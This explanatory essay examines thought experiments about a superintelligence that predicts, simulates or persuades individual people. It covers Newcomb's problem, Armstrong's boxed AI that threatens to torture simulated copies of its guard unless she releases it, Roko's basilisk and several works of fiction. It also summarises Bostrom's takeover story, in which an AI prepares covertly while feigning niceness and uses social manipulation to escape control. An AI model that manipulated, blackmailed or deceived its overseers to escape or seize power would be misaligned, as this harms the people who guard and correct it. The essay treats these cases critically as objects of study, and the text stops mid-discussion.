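# Scenarios of a superintelligence that models and persuades individual people, and how to judge them

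## What kind of scenario is this, and what does it assume?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a story about one person and a machine far more capable than any human. Depending on the version, the machine predicts the person's choices, runs a copy of their mind, wins their affection over months of conversation, or finds the sentence that makes a guard open a door. Philosophers use such stories to test ideas about free will and rational choice, and writers on AI risk use them to explain how a system confined to a computer could have large effects outside it.

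The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the second use in his widely read 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the book's sixth chapter for a reading group on the forum LessWrong, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI would use to escape human control, gain support and encourage the courses of action it prefers. The other five are intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

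### Terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but remains subject to physical law. The first half of this definition follows Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, who included social skills among the fields where it would excel and left open whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single human brain. The second half follows Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, who ask what such a system could not do even with as much computing power and memory as anyone likes. Any limit they find also applies to weaker systems.

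By definition, a superintelligence has better social skills than any human, but how much it could achieve with them remains open. Heninger and Johnson point out that there can be little room to outperform humans at a task, either because humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Changing a determined person's mind could turn out to be that hard. Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans, though writers differ on how far beyond.

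American government documents use "superintelligence" in another sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" in most non-statutory documents, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. An agency's page on "Super Intelligence" may therefore describe an ordinary chatbot.

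A person model is any representation of a particular person that can be used to predict what that person will do, believe or say. A shop assistant who knows what a regular customer will order has one, and so does a bank with a credit file. A simulation of a person is a person model that reproduces the internal process behind the person's behaviour. In some stories, the simulation is close enough to the original to have experiences.

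Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication alone. This excludes bribery, which involves money, and coercion, which takes options away. Persuasion can be unintentional. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, recall the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 talked at length with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and concluded that it was sentient. Google had not meant the model to convince him of this.

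Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons openly and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. In its opening example, Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He might exaggerate the advantages of his choice, make her doubt her own judgement, or nag her until she gives in. People commonly call nagging manipulation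 even though it hides nothing, but under the definition above it counts only if it wears down Tonya's judgement. A story that ends with "the AI manipulated him" may therefore describe anything from a lie to mere persistence, which require very different abilities from the AI.

### Prediction, simulation and control

Predicting a person, copying them and steering them are different abilities, and in everyday life each occurs without at least one of the others. Writers often assume that a machine that can predict a person can also copy and steer them.

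Weather forecasters predict tomorrow's rain and can do nothing to stop it. They have prediction without control.

The same forecasters' computer models can also simulate weather realistically without predicting it. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially. A weather model run three weeks ahead can still produce realistic storms, but on the wrong days. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, such forecasts do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. Similarly, a copy of a person might write letters that her colleagues would take for hers and still wrongly predict what she will decide on Tuesday.

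The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level so that customers will choose it. This is control without a person model, since she has never met most of her customers and relies on a rule about people in general. The rule lets her shift the day's sales, but she cannot control what any particular diner chooses. She also says nothing to anybody, so her influence is not persuasion. The stories about superintelligence usually need more than such a rule, because what happens in them depends on one individual.

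To persuade a particular person, the system has to predict what she would do after hearing each of many things that nobody has yet told her, not just what she will do if left alone. Heninger and Johnson argue that manipulating a person is easier if one can predict their response to anything one might show or tell them, and that unpredictability in human behaviour would make precise, long-term control harder even for a superintelligence.

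### Four premises

Suppose that a system has the goal of getting Ingrid Pohl, an administrator at a hospital, to sign a supply contract. It has ten years of her messages. She has not made up her mind, and she is free to refuse. Nearly every story about a superintelligence and a single person has the same structure as this one and combines four premises:

- the system has data about the person;
- it can build an accurate person model from them;
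- it has the computation to search for the right words or acts;
- it has a channel through which these reach the person.

The four premises fit together as follows. Let *D* be the record of Pohl's messages and *m* a possible message to her. The person model produces *p*(sign | *m*, *D*), an estimate of the probability that she signs after reading *m*. The system then searches the set *M* of messages that could reach her and sends the one with the highest estimate. The first premise supplies *D*, the second supplies *p*, the third makes the search possible, and the fourth determines which messages are in *M*.

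Ten years of messages contain a lot about Pohl, including how she answers suppliers, what she complains about and whose advice she takes. They leave out her telephone calls and the thoughts she didn't write down, and they record her replies only to what people actually wrote to her. If the winning message is unlike anything in the record, the system must extrapolate how she would respond.

The second premise is distinct from general cleverness, and game-playing programs give some evidence of this. Burtell and Woodside describe an agent that learned a no-communication version of the strategy game Diplomacy only by playing against itself. It beat humans in a two-player game but did extremely poorly among programs trained on human play, whose habits it had never encountered. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 for the version with conversation, predicted what the other players intended and used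 those predictions to shape its messages. It came first in an eight-game tournament against 21 people. Cicero needed no ten-year file on any opponent, so data about people in general can partly replace the data about one person that the stories rely on. But its success is limited to a game with fixed rules and a small set of moves.

The third premise is more demanding than it looks, because there are so many possible messages. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>300</sup> sequences of 100 words, far more than any physical computer could try one by one, although a good model would let the system skip nearly all of them. Some stories remove the difficulty by assuming unlimited computation, which means the system can carry out any calculation it needs without using time or energy. Even this would not let Pohl's would-be persuader make up for a poor person model, because the system picks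 the message with the highest *estimated* chance of success, and the more candidates it examines, the more likely it is to pick one whose chance the model overestimates.

The channel is easy to overlook because stories usually begin with the conversation already under way. Pohl has to read the message and give weight to whoever appears to have sent it. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, on whom Burtell and Woodside draw, counted the communicator's trustworthiness and perceived intentions among the factors that decide whether persuasion works. Companion chatbots show that software can gain this kind of trust, though an unknown supplier writing to a hospital starts with much less of it. Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft first developed in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. An in-house study found that its sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with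 nine for text exchanges between humans. People who used Replika, a similar product, moved fairly quickly to sharing intimate details of their lives.

A premise is essential if weakening it overturns the scenario's conclusion. Which of the four are essential depends on Pohl's situation in the story. If the contract is the cheapest on offer and she is looking for a supplier, an ordinary sales letter might be enough, and the ten years of messages add little. If she has good reasons to refuse, all four premises are essential.

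None of the four concerns the system's motives. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates a system's power from its goals. One premise of Bostrom's case, labelled "Superpower", is that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring the earth's resources, including humans, under its control. A separate premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that its goals could be almost anything. A critic may accept the orthogonality thesis and reject "Superpower". The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse; Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

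### Three uses of a scenario

How much the doubtful premises matter depends on what someone is using the story for.

A scenario that tests a principle only has to be coherent. An example from the free will debate is global manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, perhaps by engineering the brain directly. Most people judge that the victim has lost her free will. Some philosophers argue from this that anyone in a deterministic universe is in an analogous position, and so would not be free either. A critic has to find a contradiction in the story or a relevant difference between the victim and the rest of us, because the argument doesn't depend on whether neurosurgeons can reprogram people.

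A scenario that illustrates a mechanism must be possible, but it need not be likely. Bostrom's book has a takeover story in four stages: researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself; the AI comes to do most of the work of improving itself; it prepares covertly while pretending to be nice; and it then acts openly. The story shows how abilities such as social manipulation could fit into a larger plan. One impossible step would spoil that explanation, so Davis's doubt about power and the limits that Heninger and Johnson describe are both relevant to it.

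A scenario offered as a forecast must be probable. In 1998 Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the capacity of the human brain at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and extrapolated the growth of processor speeds to see when computers would match it. A slowdown in chip manufacturing would be a serious objection to this forecast, and so would a better estimate of the brain's capacity. The forecast can be checked when the period it covers ends.

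Anyone can put the story of Pohl to each of these uses, and the replies that count change with the use.

| Claim made with the story | The story must be | A reply that counts | A reply that misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl could sign freely even if a system had foreseen it with certainty | Coherent | The story contradicts itself if Pohl can read the forecast and do the opposite | No system has records that complete |
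| A system could obtain a contract without breaking into any computer | Possible | Every contract needs a second signature from someone the system cannot reach | Most attempts would fail |
| Within five years, systems will regularly obtain contracts this way | Probable | Systems with such records have rarely managed it | Nothing in physics forbids it |

Many disputes about these scenarios come from judging one use by the standard of another. For example, a sceptic may dismiss a thought experiment because nobody will ever build the machine in it, or an advocate may defend a forecast by saying that critics cannot rule it out, which would be enough only for a claim about possibility. The confusion is hardest to notice when one speaker switches between uses. Someone may introduce the system that writes to Pohl as a supposition, then explain how it would find the right words, and finally urge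 hospitals to prepare for it. That recommendation needs evidence that the scenario is probable, which the speaker has not given.

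## How do thought experiments about being predicted or simulated work?

Philosophers use Newcomb's problem to test two principles of rational choice, which is the least demanding of these uses because the story only has to be coherent. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. Two stories from 2010 add a threat and replace Newcomb's unnamed predictor with an AI. In one, the AI says it will run copies of the person it is talking to. In the other, which became famous as Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who failed to help build it.

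### Newcomb's problem

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes a game with a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the game, a being that is very good at predicting people forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

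| | The being expected one box | The being expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) describes a being that, as far as the player knows, has never been wrong about her and has often been right about other people in the same game. She concludes that its prediction is "almost certainly" correct, but Nozick does not make the being infallible.

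The argument for taking one box treats the choice as evidence. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. Suppose that the being is right with probability *p* whichever choice the player makes, and that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Then:

- taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average;
- taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, because the million is there only if the being made a mistake.

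At *p* = 0.99, this gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two values are equal when 2*p* × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected value whenever the being is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the being doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would be 55% if the opaque box held $10,000 instead of $1,000,000.

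The argument for taking both boxes, as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* presents it, is that the being has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the player's choice cannot change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Philosophers call this reasoning dominance.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. Its supporters reject the evidential calculation because it uses one probability that the opaque box is full if the player takes one box (*p*) and another if she takes both (1 − *p*), although nothing she does can move the money. They use a single probability, *q*, for both choices. Taking one box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is and however accurate the being is.

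A column in Scientific American (1974) reported that many readers had objected to the dominance argument for taking both boxes because it assumes that the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of the choice, which is false here. The causal theorist answers that causal independence is enough. The column also considered a version in which a friend can see into the opaque box from behind. The friend would want the player to take both boxes, whatever was in the opaque one.

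One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward an irrational disposition, which doesn't make the choice rational. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing by arguing that once a player expects to take both boxes, the only aim that could justify doing so is to get more than she would have got by taking one, and that this aim is unintelligible. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, takes the other side and treats the problem as a counterexample to the evidential rule.

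Philosophers still disagree about the answer. According to Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly on what it was. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Being right 50.05% of the time across a crowd is not enough to support the one-box argument. Suppose that 60% of people under forty take one box, that 60% of older people take both, and that the being predicts from date of birth alone. It is right 60% of the time. But a thirty-year-old player who knows its method knows that it expected her to take one box, so the million is there whatever she now does. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, and even an evidential theorist should take both boxes. The one-box argument depends on a forecast that varies with the individual's choice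 in a way she cannot work out beforehand, which requires a person model, although a weak one would do.

How the being makes its prediction can also matter. Suppose it runs a conscious simulation of the player and fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes that box alone. A player who knows this can't be sure that she is the original. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the opaque box is full, so a causal decision theorist who wants the original to get rich has a reason to take only that box.

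### The threat to copy the listener

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, based a story on that uncertainty, which he posted on LessWrong in 2010. A superintelligence sits in an isolated computer, and a guard who talks to it through a text terminal has refused to let it out. The AI says that unless she lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of her. Each copy will start in the situation she was in five minutes ago and have the same conversation. If a copy refuses to let the AI out, the AI will torture it for a thousand years of experienced time. The AI then asks the guard how certain she is that she is outside the computer.

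The question gives even a guard who doesn't care about copies a reason to take the threat seriously, because it raises the possibility that she is one of them. The AI's use of the future tense doesn't prove that no copies exist yet, since every copy would hear the same words and could reason in the same way.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already analysed a case with this structure in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate if he does not surrender within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate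 as that he is Dr. Evil.

Suppose there are *N* copies of the guard and one original, all in the same state of mind. If she gives equal credence (degree of belief) to being each of these *N* + 1 people, each possibility gets 1/(*N* + 1), so her credence in being one of the *N* copies is *N*/(*N* + 1). That is 50% with one copy, 90% with nine, and 99.9999% with a million.

#### Are the copies conscious?

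If running a copy produces no experience, anyone who is having an experience can rule out being a copy. The formula then does not apply, however exactly the copy reproduces the guard's behaviour. The argument therefore requires the copies to be conscious, and whether any computer could simulate a brain in a way that produces consciousness is an open question.

#### Do they have the guard's evidence?

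The guard's state of mind includes her childhood memories, the ache in her shoulder and the view from the window. To reproduce that state exactly in a copy, the AI would need something closer to a scan of her brain than to the conversation it has had with her over a text terminal.

The AI might invent the missing memories, and invented memories could feel as real as true ones. But the copy and the guard would then be in different states of mind, and Elga's principle covers only people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. He explicitly does not ask anyone to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat, which would be a different world from the one we take ourselves to be in. A guard who suspects that the AI made up her whole past has a sceptical worry like the one about the vat, and *N*/(*N* + 1) doesn't measure how likely it is to be true.

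People with identical experiences might still have different evidence. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), notes that on some theories a person's evidence is what she knows. On these theories, the guard's evidence rules out her being a copy, because she knows that she has hands and a copy doesn't know this. Weatherson doesn't consider this objection devastating, since Elga would reject such theories, but people who accept them have a reason to reject the argument.

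#### Is equal credence right?

Elga argues for it with a coin. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and then duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about the man who wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss had no influence on the duplication.
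3. It should also be 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The last two claims together imply that "tails and I am Al" has the same credence as "tails and I am the duplicate". The total credence in tails is 90%, so each gets 45%. By the second claim, "heads and I am Al" must get a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves the other 5% of the credence in heads for "heads and I am the duplicate". The total credence in "I am Al" is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

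The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is exactly the condition in the third claim. Elga holds that he has learned nothing about the coin from waking.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga makes the same well-known mistake as people who see no point in switching doors in the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three.

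Weatherson objects more generally that having no reason to favour either of two possibilities is uncertainty, and should not be treated as a known 50% risk. He also shows that the principle conflicts with a standard axiom of probability when there are infinitely many duplicates, though a threat involving a few million copies avoids that problem.

These objections matter less to the guard than to Elga, because the guard can be frightened without being exactly 99.9999% sure that she is a copy. Let *c* be her credence that she is a copy, *T* how bad the torture would be for her, and *D* how bad it would be to free the AI. Her expected loss is *cT* if she refuses and (1 − *c*)*D* if she agrees, since only the original can free the AI. A guard who reasons this way gives in if *cT* is larger than (1 − *c*)*D*. Even a modest *c* could be enough if *T* is very large and *D* is not.

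With equal credence, *c*/(1 − *c*) is *N*, and the condition becomes *NT* > *D*. A guard who was certain of being the original, but cared about each copy as much as about herself, would use the same condition. Uncertainty about whether she is a copy therefore gives a selfish guard a reason to count the copies' suffering. An unselfish guard already has that reason, unless identical copies don't count separately, a question that *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises.

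The guard also has only the AI's word that the copies exist, whereas Elga stipulates that the Philosophy Defense Force never sends false messages. If she gives the claim a probability of 1%, and hearing a larger number doesn't change that, her credence in being a copy cannot exceed 1%, however many copies the AI claims to have. Some philosophers would reject this limit because they hold that finding oneself in a situation is evidence for theories on which many people are in it. On that view, a 1% chance of a million copies would leave her almost certain that she is one. But the view would also reward the AI for naming larger numbers, which is a reason to doubt the view.

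Elga was uneasy about where his argument leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by creating duplicates of his own, whom he would torture if they surrendered. The fate of the Earth might then depend on which side could make more duplicates. If Dr. Evil made *M* of them, his chance of being a duplicate who must surrender to avoid torture would fall to *N*/(*N* + *M* + 1).

#### Would the AI carry out the threat?

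Once the guard has refused and is reaching for the switch, torturing copies gains the AI nothing. It takes computation that the AI could use for another attempt. The guard cannot see whether the torture happens, so an AI that only pretended to torture them would frighten her just as much.

The AI also has only the minute before the guard cuts the power. Simulating a million copies for a thousand years each means a billion years of experience, so it would have to run human minds at a combined 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> times normal speed. It could instead threaten to torture the copies after escaping some other way, but then it would not have needed the guard's agreement to escape.

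Armstrong also asked readers to consider an AI that the guard knows is trustworthy by design. The guard then has no reason to suspect a bluff. However, the scenario now depends on the AI's honesty, and the designers would have had to build a system that never lies but is willing to torture.

### Refusing threats

Most replies to Armstrong's story look for a flaw in the threat, but one can also accept every premise and consider which people the AI would threaten. Let *y* be the probability that the guard gives in, *G* what the AI gains if she does, and *L* what it loses if she switches it off. Threatening her benefits the AI on average only if *yG* is larger than (1 − *y*)*L*. If she has a fixed policy of switching off any AI that threatens her, *y* is zero. An AI that can simulate her accurately knows this and does better to keep quiet.

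The policy thus works because of the same accuracy that makes the threat frightening. If a committed guard hears the threat anyway, this is some evidence that the AI's model of her is poor, and therefore that its supposed copies of her are not in her state of mind.

According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article in the LessWrong wiki, the best general-purpose response to blackmail appears to be a credible commitment never to give in. The article connects this with updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed. In the theory's standard form, an agent evaluates whole policies (what to do in each situation it might face) before acting. A policy of giving in attracts threats, even though giving in may look like the better act once a threat has arrived.

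The reply has gaps. A frightened person may not be able to keep to a policy, and an AI that can predict her can predict that too. A blackmailer might also commit first to threatening everyone regardless of how they respond, and then both sides lose when its victim refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, has suggested how to deal with such commitments in a bargaining game where the players get nothing unless they agree. If he thinks $5 is a fair share for the other player and that player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so making it early or stubbornly gains nothing. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess about a general rule. According to LessWrong, nobody yet has a formal theory of agents that are safe from blackmail.

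Armstrong's scenario is also weak as an account of how an AI might escape. An AI that could faithfully simulate the guard millions of times would not need torture, because it could try a different opening remark on each copy and send the real guard whichever one worked.

### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument in which the threat comes from an AI that nobody has built yet. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if the argument were sound, just hearing it would put a person in danger.

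The argument relies on a dispute about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, both receive $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But two exact copies of a player will make the same move, so both get more if they cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, which takes such correlations into account. Under this theory, players who know enough about each other's reasoning cooperate even if they never communicate.

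Roko noticed that the same link might permit blackmail across time. Suppose that Alice, who lives now, knows the program of Bob, an AI that will exist later. Bob's program rewards Alice if she left him money and harms her if she didn't. Alice can foresee this, so the threat can move her before Bob exists. Roko applied the idea to an AI with the goal that Yudkowsky had sketched for a safe superintelligence, which was to pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The argument runs:

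- such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because it would do so much good;
- people who expected it to punish them for withholding help would give more money to bring it about;
- it might therefore commit itself to punishing those who had known of the risks from advanced technology and had not given all their disposable income;
- it would aim above all at people who had thought about this argument, since they were the best placed to foresee what it would do.

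Popular versions of Roko's basilisk usually add a copy of the person being punished. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes an AI that threatens to clone a person and torture the clone. The passage preserved on LessWrong from Roko's post mentions only punishment, but the AI would need such a copy to punish anyone who had died before it was built.

#### What happened on LessWrong

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry comment, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic for several years. Outsiders concluded that the forum's members believed the argument. Because discussion was banned on the forum, the critical website RationalWiki became the main source on the affair. In 2014, the magazine Slate called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

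Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a post on LessWrong, corrects two parts of the legend. Commenters there promptly rejected the argument, and Roko presented it as a reason nobody should build an AI with that goal, not as a reason to donate. Both the post and the wiki article come from the community whose reputation was at stake, so readers may want to trust them a little less. Still, the wiki article notes that people who say the members were terrified have cited little evidence beyond the ban. Roko did report that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had terrible nightmares about the idea, so the argument could distress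 someone even if it was unsound.

#### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the AI would have no reason to punish anyone. By the time it exists, people will already have given their money or kept it, so punishing them would use resources and could not change the past.

This is a causal theorist's objection, and Roko had an AI with a different decision theory in mind. Yudkowsky accepts that most arguments against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken this objection. But he also sees a second obstacle, because the AI does best if people comply out of belief in the punishment and it never uses resources to punish them. The threat works on a person only if she can tell an AI that would carry it out from one that would not, which requires knowing the AI's program in detail. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knows enough to be blackmailed this way, even on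 purpose.

The basilisk argument requires a person to have an accurate model of a superintelligence, which reverses the usual arrangement in these stories, where the superintelligence models the person. A person with only a vague idea of the AI will have the same vague idea whether or not it really punishes people. Its decision then has no effect on hers, so it gains nothing by punishing people.

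Others object to the goal Roko gave the AI. A system that pursued what people would want on reflection would hardly torture them for not giving enough to charity. The policy of refusing threats also applies here, because the AI has no reason to threaten people who would never give in, and people could only encounter its threats by imagining them.

Even someone who dismissed all this would not know what to do, because there are many possible future AIs. One might punish people who failed to help build it. A rival might punish those who helped the first, and a third might punish anyone who gave in to blackmail. Philosophers have long made the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because the possible reward is infinite. They point out that there are many possible gods, and some may punish people who believe in others. The Conversation's *Elon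 Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* draws the parallel and observes that both bets assume a vengeful power.

A defender could reply that the demands do not cancel exactly, because an AI that punishes people for not building it has a better chance of being built than one that punishes its builders. But this favours every AI that demands its own creation, and people cannot give the same money to all of them. The defender would have to show that one particular AI is much more likely than its competitors. Otherwise, the argument has the same problem as Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which someone tries to win an argument by naming a harm so large that its tiny probability seems not to matter.

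### How accurate each model has to be

The three stories differ widely in what they need from a model, and in the basilisk the model runs in both directions.

| Story | Who models whom | What the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The being models the player | Forecasts right more than 50.05% of the time, on grounds she can't work out for herself |
| Simulated copies | The AI models the guard | Copies that have experiences indistinguishable from hers |
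| Roko's basilisk | A person models the AI, and the AI models the person | Enough knowledge of the AI's program to tell a real threat from a bluff, and a copy with experiences if the person has died |

A colleague who knew the player well might predict accurately enough for Newcomb's problem. The thought experiment about copies requires the copies to have experiences, which better forecasting alone would not give them. Suppose a system correctly predicted every contract that Ingrid Pohl, the hospital administrator, would sign in the next ten years. It might do so using only a rule about prices and delivery times, in which case she would have no reason to wonder whether she was a simulation inside it.

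## How do stories about an AI that courts or persuades one person work?

A storyteller could use "persuasion" to describe methods that require very different abilities. For example, an AI could get Ingrid Pohl to sign a supply contract by offering her a good price, by convincing her that the other suppliers are about to go bankrupt, or by sending the contract at the end of a double shift, when she is too tired to read it.

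The AI needs the least insight into Pohl when it gives her what she wants. It can offer several contracts and let her choose the one that suits her. In the notation used earlier, *p*(sign | *m*, *D*) is high for almost any clear message *m*, and her file *D* hardly changes it. A low price is not persuasion in the strict sense, but giving people what they want overlaps with persuasion when they want the conversation itself, as people who grow attached to chatbots do.

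Arguing with her requires more, because the AI has to know the subject, the claims she already accepts and the objections she will raise. It needs to know less about her when the argument is a proof, since a proof can convince anyone able to follow it.

Exploiting a weakness can require the most insight or very little. Nearly everyone judges badly when drunk or exhausted, so the AI can exploit that with only general knowledge of people. To exploit a weakness peculiar to Pohl, it must learn what the weakness is, when she is most vulnerable and what she will do then, which requires an accurate model of her.

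### When the offer does the work

Marc Stiegler's short story *The Gentle Seduction* (1989) follows a woman who works with trees and flowers into a future of headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality. Leveau-Vallier (2016), a short notice of the story, explains that each invention worries her until she tries it, and then the worry no longer seems to matter. The publisher's description of Stiegler (1990), the collection that includes the story, describes technology as the "gentle seducer". Winning her over takes no knowledge of her in particular. The inventions only have to be as good as they seem when she tries them, and Stiegler wrote them that way.

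Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, names Stiegler's story as an inspiration for *The Gentle Romance* (2025), in which the seducer is an AI. The unnamed hero wears augmented reality glasses for months with the built-in assistant switched off, because he hates the idea of an AI watching and judging him. He finally turns it on because every app on the glasses has a different AI, and the one that helps him write code can't read his email. Over the following years he accepts more devices and services.

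| What he wants | What he accepts | What the AI can then use |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant that understands his commands | The built-in assistant | Everything his glasses have recorded |
| Time to think about all the information he receives | A "meta-self" that predicts what he would conclude after longer reflection | His answers when it asks what would have helped an earlier version of him |
| A meta-self that sounds less alien | A desk scanner that reads thoughts by ultrasound | His brain activity |
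| A scanner he can wear anywhere | A portable headset | The firing of individual neurons |
| The memories of the copies he runs of parts of his mind | A surgical implant | The ability to write memories as well as read them |

The AI never needs the data in a row to get him to agree to that row. He agrees because the device is useful, and the AI gets a better model of him afterwards. In fact, he is buying the model's accuracy. When he first overcomes his distrust, the AI has only a convenient product to offer.

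The assistant's one sustained argument in the story fails to persuade him. It tells him that poverty will soon end, that people will live in virtual worlds, and that his future self will look back and love the person he is now. He accuses it of making things up, and it tells him to wait and see. At the end of the story he does look back on his younger self with love, but by then the AI has had decades to shape him.

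Ngo shows on a smaller scale how this shaping works. The meta-self speaks to the hero in his own voice, and at first it calls him an idiot, as he often calls himself. After he spends a few days recording only gentle messages, its predictions become gentler, which makes it easier for him to be kind to himself. He hears each prediction before he acts, so the predictions help bring about what they describe. The meta-self also prompts him to ask out Elena, whom he later marries.

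Ngo leaves out who runs the service and what they gain from it. When a friend shows the hero a way of receiving messages as abstract images, he wonders whether someone could hide subliminal messages in them. Nobody answers, and he goes home and tries it. A reader can take the same events as the story of a lonely man who flourishes or of a man who gradually hands himself over to the AI. His reasons for accepting each device would be the same in both versions. Whether things end well depends on the goals of the AI and its owners, which the author can choose to make good.

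In Yudkowsky's *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), the AI acts without waiting for anyone's consent. Stephen Grass, a married man, wakes to find that it has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus, improved their health and made each person a new partner designed to suit them. It tells him it can already predict every argument he will make. Almost 90% of people have asked for its death, and a safety rule will take effect at 90%.

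The AI has an excellent model of Grass and uses it to choose its gifts, but it has not won him over. It has satisfied some of his wishes and ignored others, above all his wish to stay with his wife. He could have refused if the AI had been able to do no more than make offers.

### One AI that uses every method

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, combines all three mechanisms. One of Iceman's aims was to draw attention to AI safety, according to the novella's page on TV Tropes, a fan-written guide. In the story, Hanna, who runs a game studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online My Little Pony game for the toy company Hasbro. CelestAI's one goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It invents a way to move people's minds permanently into the game, which destroys their bodies. It needs each person's consent and is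 not allowed to coerce anyone.

Some people need little persuading. Many of the first to upload are terminally ill, and a girl called Rachel is running away from an abusive mother. CelestAI hardly has to understand them as individuals, because the game offers an escape that anyone in their position might take.

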